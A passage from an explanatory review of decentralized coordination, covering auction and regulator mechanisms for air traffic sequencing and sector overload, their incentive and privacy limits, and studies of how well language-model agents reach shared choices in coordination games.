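If each aircraft's choice takes one second to broadcast, the median auction lasts 53 seconds and the longest lasts 6 minutes and 20 seconds. Im and colleagues consider this feasible. An aircraft flying at 250 knots would cover about 26 nautical miles during the longest auction, so all the aircraft would have to start negotiating well before the waypoint.

Nearly all of this time is spent waiting for broadcasts. In a later study with three air traffic centres, *Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (Im, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) measured a median computing time of 0.03 milliseconds for the trading. It also reports that the auction finishes far sooner than the theoretical limit across varying numbers of agents and options.

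Shrinking the trading unit faster, one of two ways Im and colleagues tried to speed up the four-aircraft auction, made little difference. They tested decrement factors from 0.3 to 0.99, and values below 0.9 did not save a significant number of steps. At 0.99, the median rose only to 57 steps, but the longest auction took 1,680 steps, or 28 minutes at one step a second. Total cost and fairness hardly changed.

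Stopping the auction early saved time but produced much worse choices. In these tests, the group had to adopt whichever order the most aircraft had named by the deadline. When the auction stopped at the fifth step, after each aircraft had had only one chance to state a preference, the median optimality gap was 182.7%, meaning a total cost nearly three times the minimum, compared with 0% for full auctions. The median Gini index was 0.449 instead of 0.181. First choices reveal little about how much each aircraft has at stake. Agents reveal this only by continuing to insist as the price rises, so a deadline removes information the auction needs.

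### Holding out for more

All of these simulations assume that agents follow the rules. Each prescribed move is stepwise rational, but an agent that looks ahead can have a reason to break them.

The following calculation uses the rules and numbers of Im and colleagues but is not from their paper. At step 4 of the running example, agent 2 should name option 2, because its current costs are 8.2 for option 1 and 6.6 for option 2. Suppose it names option 1 once more. Agent 1 then faces costs of 8.4 for option 1 and 5.6 for option 2, so it names option 2 again and promises another unit. Agent 2 names option 2 at step 6. The auction ends at step 7 with both agents on option 2, as before, but agent 1 now owes two units instead of one. Agent 2's final cost falls from 7.8 to 6.6, and agent 1's rises from 4.8 to 5.6.

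Agent 2 can gain more by continuing. The table assumes that agent 1 follows the rules throughout and that the tolerance is small.

| Times agent 2 names option 1 | Option adopted | Payment | Agent 1's final cost | Agent 2's final cost |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1, as the rules prescribe | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 1 unit | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| 2 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 2 units | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 or 4 | Option 2 | Agent 1 pays 3 units | 6.4 | 5.4 |
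| 5 or more | Option 1 | Agent 2 pays 4 units | 6.8 | 11.8 |

Simple stubbornness fails here, although it worked in the narrow street. If agent 2 never gives way, it gets option 1 but has to pay for it, which leaves it with a higher cost than option 2 with no payment.

But agent 2 can stop in time without knowing agent 1's costs, just by watching the broadcasts. It can keep naming option 1 until agent 1 names option 1 too, at step 9, and then switch to option 2 on its next turn. Agent 1 then goes back to option 2, and the auction ends with a payment of three units.

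Nobody could prove that agent 2 was bluffing, because an honest agent with a stake between 3 and 5 units would also name option 1 exactly twice, as agent 2 does in the second row. Because costs are private, a rule against holding out would be hard to enforce.

If both agents held out like this, each waiting for the other to waver, the promises would grow with every turn, the balances would never repeat, and the auction would never end. The proof that it ends therefore assumes that agents follow the rules, even when they could gain by breaking them.

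Later papers by Im and colleagues describe this limit differently. In a 2026 research summary, Im lists "incentive compatibility under self-interested behavior" among the auction's established properties. In mechanism design, the term usually means that agents cannot gain by misrepresenting their preferences, but the hold-out calculation shows that they can. Im seems to use the term more loosely, explaining it by saying that coordination must be individually rational. Im and colleagues are more precise in their paper on oversight, where they describe the agents as "self-interested but protocol-compliant" and leave robustness against non-compliant agents to future work.

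This matters most when the same agents meet often. An aircraft that takes part once may not bother to work out a strategy, but an airline whose aircraft participate daily could write the hold-out rule into their software. The simulations do not show how the auction would perform then. A test in which some agents hold out would show how well it still keeps total cost and inequality low.

### Does the payment compensate the loser?

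In the running example, the auction ends with option 2 and a payment of one unit, terms that agent 2 had already turned down. At step 2, agent 2 could see that these terms would cost it 7.8, and it preferred option 1 at 7. Agent 1 has not improved the terms since then, but option 1's cost to agent 2 has risen to 8.2, because agent 2 promised agent 1 a unit when it named that option.

Agent 2 receives one unit but would need 1.7 to be as well off as under option 1 without payments. Im and colleagues say that a payment must be large enough for the recipient to prefer the outcome to its previous best choice. Agent 2's payment meets this condition only if the cost of its previous best choice includes the payment agent 2 itself had promised.

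Agent 2 still did better by bidding, which left it with a final cost of 7.8. If it had named option 2 at step 2, the auction would have ended with no payment and agent 2 would have had a cost of 9. The cost of a mismatch is 20. Agent 2 would willingly enter the auction if the alternative were a mismatch or a fair coin toss, but not if an existing convention already selected option 1.

The agents also need a registry, a deposit or a court to secure the settlement, even though they need no auctioneer. Once both agents have carried out option 2, agent 1 has no immediate reason to hand over the unit it owes.

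### When the more expensive option wins

The rules don't guarantee the lowest total cost. Im and colleagues acknowledge this and say only that trading often gives lower costs and fairer results than voting.

One reason is that the auction compares stakes in units of the asset. Suppose agent 1 is short of emission credits and values each at 4 instead of 0.8, with the rest of the running example unchanged. Its stake of 6 is then worth 1.5 units, less than agent 2's 1.7, so agent 1 gives way at step 3 and the auction ends on option 1 without a payment. The total cost is 17 instead of 13.

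An agent with plenty of credits therefore has an advantage, because it loses little by insisting. If the asset were money, a rich airline could outbid a poorer one whose passengers would suffer more from a delay. Economists might still call the result efficient, since at these values agent 1 could not offer enough credits to make agent 2 prefer option 2. But the total intrinsic cost would be higher than necessary.

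The four-aircraft simulations used random credit values within a fixed range. The median gap was 0%, so differences in these values seldom changed the choice. Wider differences could matter more, such as those between a large airline and the operator of a single air taxi.

### When agents are almost indifferent

With two agents and two options, the auction ends with both naming the same option, unless one of them is exactly indifferent at some point. Larger groups can enter cycles that contain several options. In the four-aircraft simulations, most cycles contained two options.

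In that case, the auction can end while agents are still naming different options. Each agent is then within ε of indifference among those options, and Im and colleagues treat this as a consensus. The rules impose the option that the most agents named last. An even split also requires a tie-breaking rule.

This matters little when the tolerance is small, because an agent that accepts the imposed option loses less than ε compared with the other options in the cycle. Holding out after the auction would risk a mismatch, and the agent would lose far more from that. A larger tolerance ends the auction sooner, but some agents lose more from the imposed choice. The early stopping test is the extreme case because it imposed the most common choice on agents that were far from indifferent.

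The auction guarantees that differences in profit become small. The final choice still depends on everyone following the same counting rule, much as they would follow a convention.

### What the choices reveal

No agent has to state its costs or how much it values the asset, which Im and colleagues present as one of the auction's main strengths. But agents have to broadcast their choices, and those choices reveal information.

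An agent's early choices suggest which option it prefers, and later ones show how strongly. In the running example, agent 2 names option 1 when the balances favour option 2 by one unit but switches when they favour it by three, so its stake must be between one and three units. Agent 1 is still insisting after two units, so its stake must be above two. Anyone who can guess what a credit is worth to an airline can turn these ranges into estimates in money.

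Longer auctions with smaller trading units reveal more of an agent's private information, because each choice the agent makes further narrows the range of possible values. In a group that meets every day, competitors could combine the results of many auctions to refine their estimates. If an agent broke the rules by holding out, these estimates would be less accurate and the agent's privacy would be better protected.

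Im and colleagues make a somewhat weaker claim in their oversight paper, that the auction avoids *direct* disclosure of how agents value the asset. This is accurate, and still an advantage over the Clarke mechanism, where agents report all their costs. In the waypoint problem, however, the aircraft broadcast their urgency factors and expected arrival times, which determine the costs in the simulation. The remaining private information is mainly the value of the credits.

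### Who makes the list?

The auction needs a list of options before it can start. In the waypoint problem, the aircraft do not strictly need a coordinator to make this list, because each can calculate every plan from the information the others broadcast. The auction can only choose from the list, and Im and colleagues point out that trading cannot improve the options, some or all of which may be poor. Their extension adds a regulator that influences which options the agents propose.

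An agent can also gain by influencing the list. The two equally urgent aircraft are due 30 seconds apart but must arrive 90 seconds apart. If aircraft 1 goes first and both report honestly, aircraft 1 arrives 30 seconds early and aircraft 2 arrives 30 seconds late. If aircraft 2 instead reports that it is due only 10 seconds after aircraft 1, the plan for this order schedules aircraft 1 to arrive 40 seconds early and aircraft 2 to arrive 50 seconds after aircraft 1's original time. Aircraft 2 was really due at 30 seconds, so it is delayed by only 20 and has shifted 10 seconds of the adjustment onto aircraft 1 before either bids.

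Im, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026) study this kind of false report in *Secure Coordination for Vertiport Sequencing in Advanced Air Mobility*. Their coordinator checks each reported arrival time against its own surveillance and discards reports that differ by more than the known margin of error. Smaller lies can pass this check, so the coordinator also gives each vehicle a trust score from 0 to 1. The lower the score, the more weight the coordinator gives its own estimate, and it plans for the worst arrival time within the margin of error around that estimate.

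Im and colleagues simulated 1,000 scenarios with five vehicles, two of which could lie. When those two told the most disruptive lies the margin allowed, the method reduced the average total cost by about 19–26% compared with a coordinator that believed every report. When everyone was honest, the same precautions raised the cost by 5–11%. The method makes lying less harmful but does not remove the reason to lie. As a next step, they suggest penalties for inconsistent reports. They assume that every vehicle keeps to the arrival time it receives.

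## What can a regulator add without choosing the outcome?

Self-interested agents may give the auction a poor list of options. Suppose a third option would cost 4.5 for agent 1 and 7.2 for agent 2. Its total cost of 11.7 is lower than option 2's 13, but it is neither agent's favourite. If each agent proposes only its favourite, the list contains only options 1 and 2, and the auction selects option 2.

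In their paper on oversight, Im and colleagues add a regulator that tells the agents how much weight to give one another's costs when they draw up proposals. The agents then trade as before, and the regulator never picks a plan itself.

### Negotiating in rounds

Each agent i starts with a reserve of Rᵢ credits, and the regulator sets a number κ, the tax parameter. The value of one credit to agent i is

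bᵢ = 1/(κRᵢ).

Nobody collects a tax. A higher κ makes each credit worth less, so an agent needs more credits to compensate the others for the same cost. An agent's whole reserve is worth Rᵢ × bᵢ = 1/κ, whatever its size. Each round has four steps:

1. Every agent proposes the plan with the lowest blended cost, which combines its own cost with a weighted average of everyone's costs. All weights start at zero, so in the first round each agent proposes its favourite.
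2. The agents run the trading auction on these proposals, which gives a provisional plan and payments.
3. The regulator compares what each agent owes with its reserve. If everyone can pay, the group adopts the plan.
4. If not, the regulator divides each overspending agent's excess by its reserve. It then adds one unit of weight, shared among the overspenders in proportion to these shortfalls, and a new round begins.

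In round r, the blended cost is

(1/r) × own cost + ((r − 1)/r) × weighted average of all agents' costs.

The table applies these rules to the running example with the third option. Each agent has 10 credits, and the trading unit is one credit.

| | κ = 0.5 | κ = 2 |
|--|--|--|
| Value of one credit | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Round 1 | Option 2 wins and agent 1 owes 5 credits | Option 2 wins, but agent 1 owes 20 credits |
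| Round 2 | Not needed | Option 3 wins and agent 2 owes about 5 credits |
| Final costs of agents 1 and 2 | 5, 8 | About 4.25, 7.45 |
| Total cost | 13 | 11.7 |

When κ is 2, agent 1 cannot pay, so all the new weight goes to agent 1's costs. In round 2, agent 2 has to count those costs as much as its own. Its blended costs are 8.5 for option 1, 6.5 for option 2 and 5.85 for option 3, so it proposes option 3. Agent 1 proposes option 2 again, but it has less at stake than agent 2, so it gives way.

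### Why efficiency takes time

A high κ makes it hard to pay for a plan that others dislike, so the agents need more rounds. With each round, their proposals take more account of the costs whose weight has increased.

Im and colleagues also derive a limit on the number of rounds. Let B be the most that the choice of plan can change any one agent's cost. They argue that by round r, no payment is worth more than B/r. Since a full reserve is worth 1/κ, everyone can pay once r reaches κB. In the example, B is 6, so the limit is 3 rounds when κ is 0.5 and 12 when κ is 2. A regulator that wants agreement within ten rounds would set κ to at most 10/B.

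One step of the proof is invalid because it assumes that the shared part of the blended cost shrinks along with the agent's own part. The proof can be fixed by also using the fact that each agent proposes the plan with its lowest blended cost, but the limit then doubles to 2κB. None of the simulations exceeded the original limit.

The theory gives a much weaker guarantee about efficiency. For n agents, the practical version of the guarantee covers only targets that allow the total cost to exceed the minimum by more than 2(n − 1)B. The total costs of any two plans differ by at most nB, so with two or more agents every plan already meets such a target.

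More rounds don't necessarily bring the weights closer together. If the same agent overspends every time, it collects all the weight, and the proposals increasingly favor that agent over the group. Agents with small reserves are more likely to gain weight this way.

### The program that the case study redesigns

Im and colleagues tested their procedure on a redesigned version of the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tool for managing flights through stormy or crowded airspace. FAA's *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014) explains that an airline can submit several routes for one flight and rate how much worse each is than the airline's favourite, in minutes of ground delay. The sample message, for a flight from Denver to Washington, lists seven options rated from 0 to 120.

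The FAA's national Command Center runs the program. According to Estes and Ball's *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2019), the software takes flights one at a time, in the order they would have reached the restricted area. For each route, it adds the necessary ground delay to the relative cost, then gives the flight the route with the lowest sum. Under the FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the airline must then file a flight plan that matches the assigned route.

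Choosing the best route for each flight separately can make the group worse off. Suppose an area can take only half its usual traffic for a long time, and a detour around it is as bad as waiting 20 minutes on the ground. Once the queue reaches 20 minutes, every flight loses the equivalent of 20 minutes, whether it waits or takes the detour. If the program had sent every other flight on the detour from the start, the rest would not have waited, and the average loss would have been 10 minutes.

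Estes and Ball also show that an airline can gain by hiding a detour. If it declares the detour, the program may reroute the flight and give its slot to another airline. If the airline doesn't declare it, it can give the slot to another of its own flights and reroute the first flight itself. They report that use of the program was still limited in 2019, partly because of the work it requires from the FAA and the airlines.

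The FAA is replacing the computer system behind the program, according to its *Flow Management Data and Services (FMDS)*, and FAA slides list a CTOP service among the planned components. Control will stay central. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), Command Center managers will use the new system to adjust schedules and routes, with a tool called SMART to prevent congestion before departure. In November 2026, the FAA deployed an AI-powered air traffic system nationwide, probably this one, according to Broderick's *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* (2026).

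### Three centres and thirty flights

In the redesigned version, the agents are regional air traffic centres instead of airlines. Chicago, Indianapolis and Atlanta have to agree on routes for 30 flights that cross all three regions. Each centre wants to minimise the complexity of the traffic in its own region, as calculated from the flow of aircraft.

Each flight has five possible routes, so there are 5³⁰ plans, or about 9 × 10²⁰, which is too many to list. Each centre looks for a good plan with a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly combines and alters promising solutions. The only options are then the three proposals, so their quality matters far more than in the waypoint problem, where the aircraft can list all 24 orders.

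Im and colleagues ran 10,000 trials, with reserves between 1 and 20 credits and κ between 0.1 and 100. Every trial used the same flights and routes, so the results show how the settings affect one traffic situation and provide no evidence about other days or regions.

When credits had a high value, 98.44% of trials ended in the first round, before the regulator had changed anything. When credits had a low value, the final plan had a lower total cost than the first round's plan in 90.28% of trials and a lower Gini index in 79.08%. These percentages don't measure the size of the improvements, and in a few trials the result got worse.

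Im and colleagues also compared the procedure with four other methods, but give no exact figures for the differences.

| Method | How it chooses | Total cost |
|--|--|--|
| Central optimum | Searches all plans for the lowest total | About the same as the procedure with a high κ |
| First come, first served | Gives each flight its most efficient route, in order of departure | About the same as with a low κ |
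| Voting | Centres vote on the first-round proposals, and chance breaks ties | Much higher, and very variable |
| Cooperative selection | Takes the first-round proposal with the lowest total | About the same as with a low κ |

With a low κ, the auction already does about as well as cooperative selection, which picks the lowest-cost of the three proposals. Further improvement requires better proposals, which the regulator's weights produce. In some trials the procedure slightly beat the central optimum, but only because the central search was also approximate.

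Voting is easy to beat here. Each centre proposes the plan it likes best and presumably votes for it, so most votes end in a three-way tie and a random draw.

Median computing time was about 4 seconds, and 95% of trials took less than 49 seconds. Almost all of this time was spent searching for proposals. These times exclude communication between centres.

### One rule for overloaded sectors

A regulator can intervene less when each agent controls its own part of the plan. *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation* (Im, Delahaye and colleagues, 2025) studies blocks of airspace, called sectors, that can safely hold only a certain number of aircraft. Each sector's manager can delay the departure of its assigned flights by up to 30 minutes, in five-minute steps. Several schedules might prevent overloads, but each manager cares most about its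 own sector.

The managers don't choose from a list. They take turns changing their own flights' departure times, and the group's plan is the schedule that remains when nobody wants another change. Overload is the number of aircraft above the limit multiplied by how long they are there, so two extra aircraft for three minutes count as 6. Each manager minimises

overload in its own sector + λ × total overload in all other sectors.

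The weight λ ranges from 0 (complete self-interest) to 1 (full cooperation). Im and colleagues call this weight κ, but it is unrelated to the tax parameter.

When λ is 1, all managers minimise the same total, so this is a potential game and the changes must stop. When λ is below 1, they are not generally guaranteed to stop, because one manager's improvement can overload another sector. The regulator therefore imposes a single rule, which forbids any change that would create an overload at a place and time that had none.

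Under this rule, the set of overloaded places and times can only shrink, which can happen only finitely many times. While the set stays the same, every improving change lowers a potential function, so the managers eventually run out of improving changes that the rule permits. The final schedule is a Nash equilibrium with respect to permitted changes. It may still contain overloads, and a manager might gain from a change that the rule forbids.

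Im's research summary describes an earlier version of this work as relieving congestion without centralised enforcement. The current paper calls the protocol "regulated", which is more accurate because managers need a common order of turns and traffic data for the whole network, and every change must pass a network-wide check.

#### Results on European flights

Im and colleagues tested the protocol on one month of flights through the 28 sectors of the Brest region in France. They first allowed at most 10 aircraft in each sector, then at most 7. The lower limit made it hard for any method to remove every overload. The delays in the table are averages per flight for the limit of 7.

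| Method | Overload removed, limit 10 | Overload removed, limit 7 | Delay | Delay after refinement |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Managers, λ = 0 | 71% | 51% | 8.3 min | 1.5 min |
| Managers, λ above 0 | 99.0–99.3% | 80.2–80.6% | 14.2–14.3 min | 2.5 min |
| First come, first served | 98.0% | 77.6% | 3.7 min | Not applied |
| Central optimum | 100% | 88.2% | 17.9 min | 2.6 min |

The smallest positive λ, one in a million, worked almost as well as full cooperation. At that weight, a manager would not accept one extra second of overload in its own sector even to spare the others 200 hours. It helps the others only when several schedules are equally good for its own sector, so breaking ties in the others' favor accounts for most of the difference between 71% and 99%.

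The advantage over first come, first served is much smaller. At first, with the limit of 7, the managers removed about 3 percentage points more overload but delayed flights almost four times as long. Delays didn't count against them, so they had no reason to prefer a short delay to a long one.

An extra optimisation then cut the average delay to 2.5 minutes without increasing any sector's overload. But it made delays less equal, raising the Gini index across sectors from about 0.58 to 0.75. Im and colleagues also warn that the refined schedule may no longer be a Nash equilibrium, so managers might want to change it again.

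The protocol's clearest advantage over central optimisation is speed. With the limit of 7, the central program took 62–71 times as long as the protocol. In a separate test with 10,000 flights and 12 groups of European countries as agents, the central program took about 622 seconds, compared with 64 for the protocol with full cooperation. First come, first served was faster than both in the Brest tests, taking about 0.04 seconds with the limit of 10.

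### What the regulator needs from the agents

Negotiation with oversight depends on agents following the rules even more than the auction does. From the second round on, an agent has to propose the plan with the lowest blended cost, even if it prefers another. If κ were 2 and agent 2 ignored the weights, kept proposing option 1 and traded on its own costs, agent 1 would owe 20 credits again in every round, and the negotiation would never end.

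The proof of the round limit assumes that agents use blended costs in the auction too, which is hard to reconcile with Im and colleagues' claim that the final selection stays noncooperative. If agents trade on their true costs, their stakes in a given pair of plans don't shrink from round to round, and the limit no longer follows.

The rules can also reward overspending. If option 3 is removed and κ stays at 2, agent 1 overspends in the first round. In the second round, agent 2 therefore has to count agent 1's costs and proposes option 2 itself. That leaves only one proposal, so the agents have nothing to trade. The final costs are 4 for agent 1 and 9 for agent 2. With κ at 0.5, agent 1 would have paid agent 2 compensation and the costs would have been 5 and 8, so agent 1 is better off because it could not pay.

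#### Shared costs and private values

Agents can calculate a weighted average only if they know one another's costs. Im and colleagues therefore use costs that the participants share or that the regulator can compute, such as congestion. An airline's losses from missed connections would qualify only if the airline disclosed them.

The value of a credit is supposed to stay private, but the regulator can calculate it. The formula requires only κ, which the regulator sets, and each agent's reserve, which the regulator needs to calculate shortfalls. Other agents can learn something too, because the weights change with the shortfalls. Im and colleagues acknowledge that repeated rounds may leak these values this way, while a negotiation that ends in the first round reveals no more than the auction does.

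The formula suits credits that exist only for the negotiation, because if agents traded in money, a regulator could not decide what a dollar was worth to them.

A regulator that knows everyone's costs could also compute the cheapest plan, the central optimum, itself. The case for negotiation then depends more on whether the regulator can impose a plan than on what it knows. In their sector study, Im and colleagues give Asian airspace as an example of a region where central flow management isn't feasible. Countries there might accept a shared protocol even if none would take orders from a common command centre.

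#### How much choice remains

The regulator's influence grows with every round. By round 10, an agent's own cost is guaranteed only a one-tenth share of its blended cost, and the weighted average makes up the rest. The agents still choose among the proposals, but those proposals increasingly reflect the regulator's weights and may differ very little from one another.

Im and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between autonomy and oversight. In their case study, outcomes came close to the central optimum only at high κ, where the agents had the least control over their proposals. At low κ the agents kept their autonomy, but the outcome was usually the same as with the auction alone. They suggest starting with a low κ and raising it during the negotiation only if the outcome remains poor, but they have not tested this.

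The sector protocol requires less of managers, because a manager with a very small λ never has to accept more overload in its own sector. But cooperating may still be against its interests if it cares about more than overload. With the limit of 7, moving from no cooperation to the smallest amount raised the average delay from 8.3 to 14.2 minutes before refinement, so a manager accountable to airlines might refuse.

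## Do language-model agents reach a shared choice?

The procedures described so far assume that agents can carry out a rule exactly. Many new agents instead run on large language models, programs trained on text that take instructions in ordinary language. Such an agent reads a description of the situation and writes its choice. It may misread the rules, or choose differently when someone rewords them. Results vary widely between models, and newer models have replaced many of those in the experiments below.

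### Agreeing on a number

The easiest test is one in which no agent gains from any particular choice. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a random number from 0 to 50 and told the group to agree on one of these starting numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason and read the others' proposals before voting on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. An ordinary program could finish this task almost at once, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number.

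Results published in March 2026 include 600 runs in which every agent was honest. The agents used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. All agents ended on the same starting number in only 41.6% of these runs. The rate was 46.6% in groups of four and 33.3% in groups of 16. The model mattered more than group size, since Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Most failed runs stalled or timed out, and few ended on an invalid number.

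The wording of the prompt also affected the results. When it warned that saboteurs might be present, although none were, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 59.1% of runs. Without the warning, it succeeded in 75.4% and took half as long.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested whether a classical agreement algorithm helps language-model agents agree. Fifteen honest agents running Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, tried to agree on a number, sometimes alongside saboteurs that pushed towards the extremes. Before an agent saw the proposals, ordinary code removed a fixed number of the highest and lowest. Without this filter, agreement became rarer as saboteurs joined, even when there were few enough for a classical algorithm to cope. With the filter, the honest agents agreed almost every time, provided that everyone could see everyone else's proposals. When agents could see only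 some of the others' proposals and there were few saboteurs, they agreed most of the time even without the filter, and adding it helped little.

The filter also helped when there were no saboteurs. When it removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, agreement rose from 6 runs in 10 to 10 in 10. The sample is small, but the increase makes sense because agents that see only a few middle values have less to choose between. The method doesn't carry over to most shared plans, however. Arrival orders, for example, have no highest or lowest values to remove.

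### One goal, several workable plans

In the next tests, all agents share an objective but can achieve it in several ways. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek simulated two to six robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and their shared objective was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. Each robot's model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged their rankings once. When several robots tried to take the same goal or square, each model separately named the robot that should have it.

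In one of their examples, robot 1 is 3 steps from the contested goal and 5 from the alternative, while robot 2 is 4 steps from the contested goal and 8 from the alternative. The team needs 8 steps if robot 1 gets the contested goal and 5 if robot 2 gets it, so both models should name robot 2. Unlike in the running example, one agreement is better for everyone.

The study covered seven small open models and 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two robots. If the models disagreed, the robots waited one step and tried again. If they disagreed a second time, a random draw decided. The table compares this method with a fixed rule that always favours the robot with the lowest number. The best possible average was 13.17 steps.

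| Model | Same choice at the first attempt | Average steps to finish | Average steps with the fixed rule |
|--|--|--|--|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 13.78 | 14.06 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 13.74 | 14.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 15.37 | 18.13 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 14.77 | 16.21 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 14.26 | 15.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 17.07 | 18.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 17.36 | 18.26 |

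The fixed rule never produces a disagreement, but it ignores distances, so teams finished later with it for every model. Teams using Qwen2.5-VL agreed more often than teams using Phi-4 but finished later. Qwen2.5-VL's first rankings were poor and kept sending robots to the same goals, which caused 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as with either Gemma model.

The set-up makes agreement easier than it would be between unrelated agents. All the robots in a team used copies of the same model, with random variation in the answers turned off. Their prompts for a given conflict differed only in which robot the model was answering for. Copies that ignored this difference would have agreed nearly every time, so the difference must account for most of the Llama models' disagreements.

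#### Models that meet as strangers

Agents from different companies have no such advantage. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had not practised together. In their main game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. They share a reward of 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob by turning on a light, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove the wall so that he can see the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

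If the players had agreed on a code, the light would earn them 10 every time. Strangers have no agreed code, so Alice does best to remove the wall, which guarantees a reward of 5. But in one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was no more reason to choose one code than the other, then chose one anyway. GPT-5.2 described the opposite code as the natural one.

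Newer models made the same mistake, though more computation before answering sometimes helped. The table shows how often each model removed the wall when playing Alice. In the remaining games, it relied on the light.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|--|--|--|--|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.2, an older model than GPT-5.6 Sol, removed the wall about 75% of the time, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better partner.

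Two programs can fail to coordinate even when the same model wrote both. Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write programs for two vehicles that meet in a tunnel with a narrow section, much like the narrow street. Claude Opus 4.5's programs always worked when the same program drove both vehicles. When each vehicle used a program the model had written on a separate occasion, they failed in two of three pairings.

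Agents can fail to match when they follow different sensible rules, even if either rule would work if both used it. In another game, players could match on a lever that paid slightly more or on one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro's programs reliably chose the higher-paying lever, while Claude Opus 4.5's chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

### When preferences conflict

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, first published in February 2026) tested 15 models on stories about risks from AI. 141 of the stories were versions of the battle of the sexes, the same kind of game as the running example. The researchers gave each side's version of a story to a separate copy of the same model, and the copies could not communicate.

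The models matched in an average of 47% of cases when the parties' preferences conflicted, compared with 80% when they didn't. The 47% rate is close to a coin toss and to the 49% in the running example when both agents randomise. Under conflicting preferences, results varied widely between models. Claude 4.5 Opus matched in 68% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 57%, GPT-5.2 in 40% and GPT-5 Nano in 23%.

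Suppose a model considers only which side prefers which option, and chooses its own side's favourite with probability p. Two copies then match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half, as with the identical vehicles in the narrow street. Claude 4.5 Opus matched more often than that, so it must have used something else in the stories that pointed both copies to the same option. GPT-5 Nano's rate is what the formula gives if a model chooses its own side's favourite either 87% or 13% of the time.

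The results without the stories support this reading. When the prompt contained only a table of payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", the average match rate fell to about 23%, and Claude 4.5 Opus fell to 11%. Llama 3.2 3B rose to 94%, but it also failed every game in which one action was plainly best for both players, so it was probably choosing the same label whatever the payoffs.

#### The first option on the list

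Agents that habitually choose the first option can appear to be coordinating. Cobben and colleagues checked for this in the game without conflict by shuffling the options. The matching rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. It fell by only 3–6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but by 21 for Qwen3 30B. Choosing the first option works if both agents see the options in the same order, but two companies' systems may well order them differently.

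In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026), Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues rotated the labels to measure the same habit. Their tests included newer models, and they told each model that its partner was a copy of itself. A score of 0 matches the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, and a score of 1 matches the best joint outcome.

With conflicting preferences, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60. In a game that pays 3 for a player's favourite, 2 for the other option and nothing for a mismatch, those scores correspond to matching 72–79% of the time. Gemma 4 E4B scored −0.88, equivalent to about 6%. The same small model settled 96.6% of the robots' conflicts at the first attempt when both copies wanted the same result. The two tests differ in other ways, but a model's record on shared goals is a poor guide to how it handles competing ones.

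#### Messages, mediators and payments

Cobben and colleagues also added a short passage to each story that reported either a message about the other side's intentions, a binding contract, a penalty, an offer of payment or a mediator's recommendation. Across six models and all types of game, the mediator raised the share of best joint choices from 62% to 93%, while contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. These figures combine games with and without conflicting preferences, so they don't show how much each addition would help in the running example.

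The test also favored the mediator, which always recommended the action that led to a good joint outcome. The result shows that models tend to follow a recommendation, as agents would follow a shared signal. Someone still has to decide what the mediator recommends, and the models never negotiated over that decision.

Messages can even do harm. In games of chicken, where two players drive at each other and each wants the other to swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 26% after a message and to 38% after a contract. Each model read that the other would swerve, so it often drove straight. Believing the message helps when both players want to make the same choice.

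Conversation between models gives mixed results. People usually match more often when they can exchange messages first, but *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that for models the effect depended on the model and the language. Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without messages in English and Arabic, especially when they played only once. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) found that communication alone was not enough for models to reach a shared choice, but models with extra training on such games tended to settle consistently on one of the equilibria.

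### Taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can alternate between the options, which gives each the same result on average as flipping a fair coin, but without relying on chance.

People often solve this problem by taking turns between the two players' favourites, but GPT-4 did not. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had models play repeated games against each other, simple strategies and people. The models did well in games that reward self-interest but poorly in the battle of the sexes, where GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. According to the study's 2023 preprint, GPT-4 did badly even against a partner that alternated, and it behaved the same way in several versions of the game.

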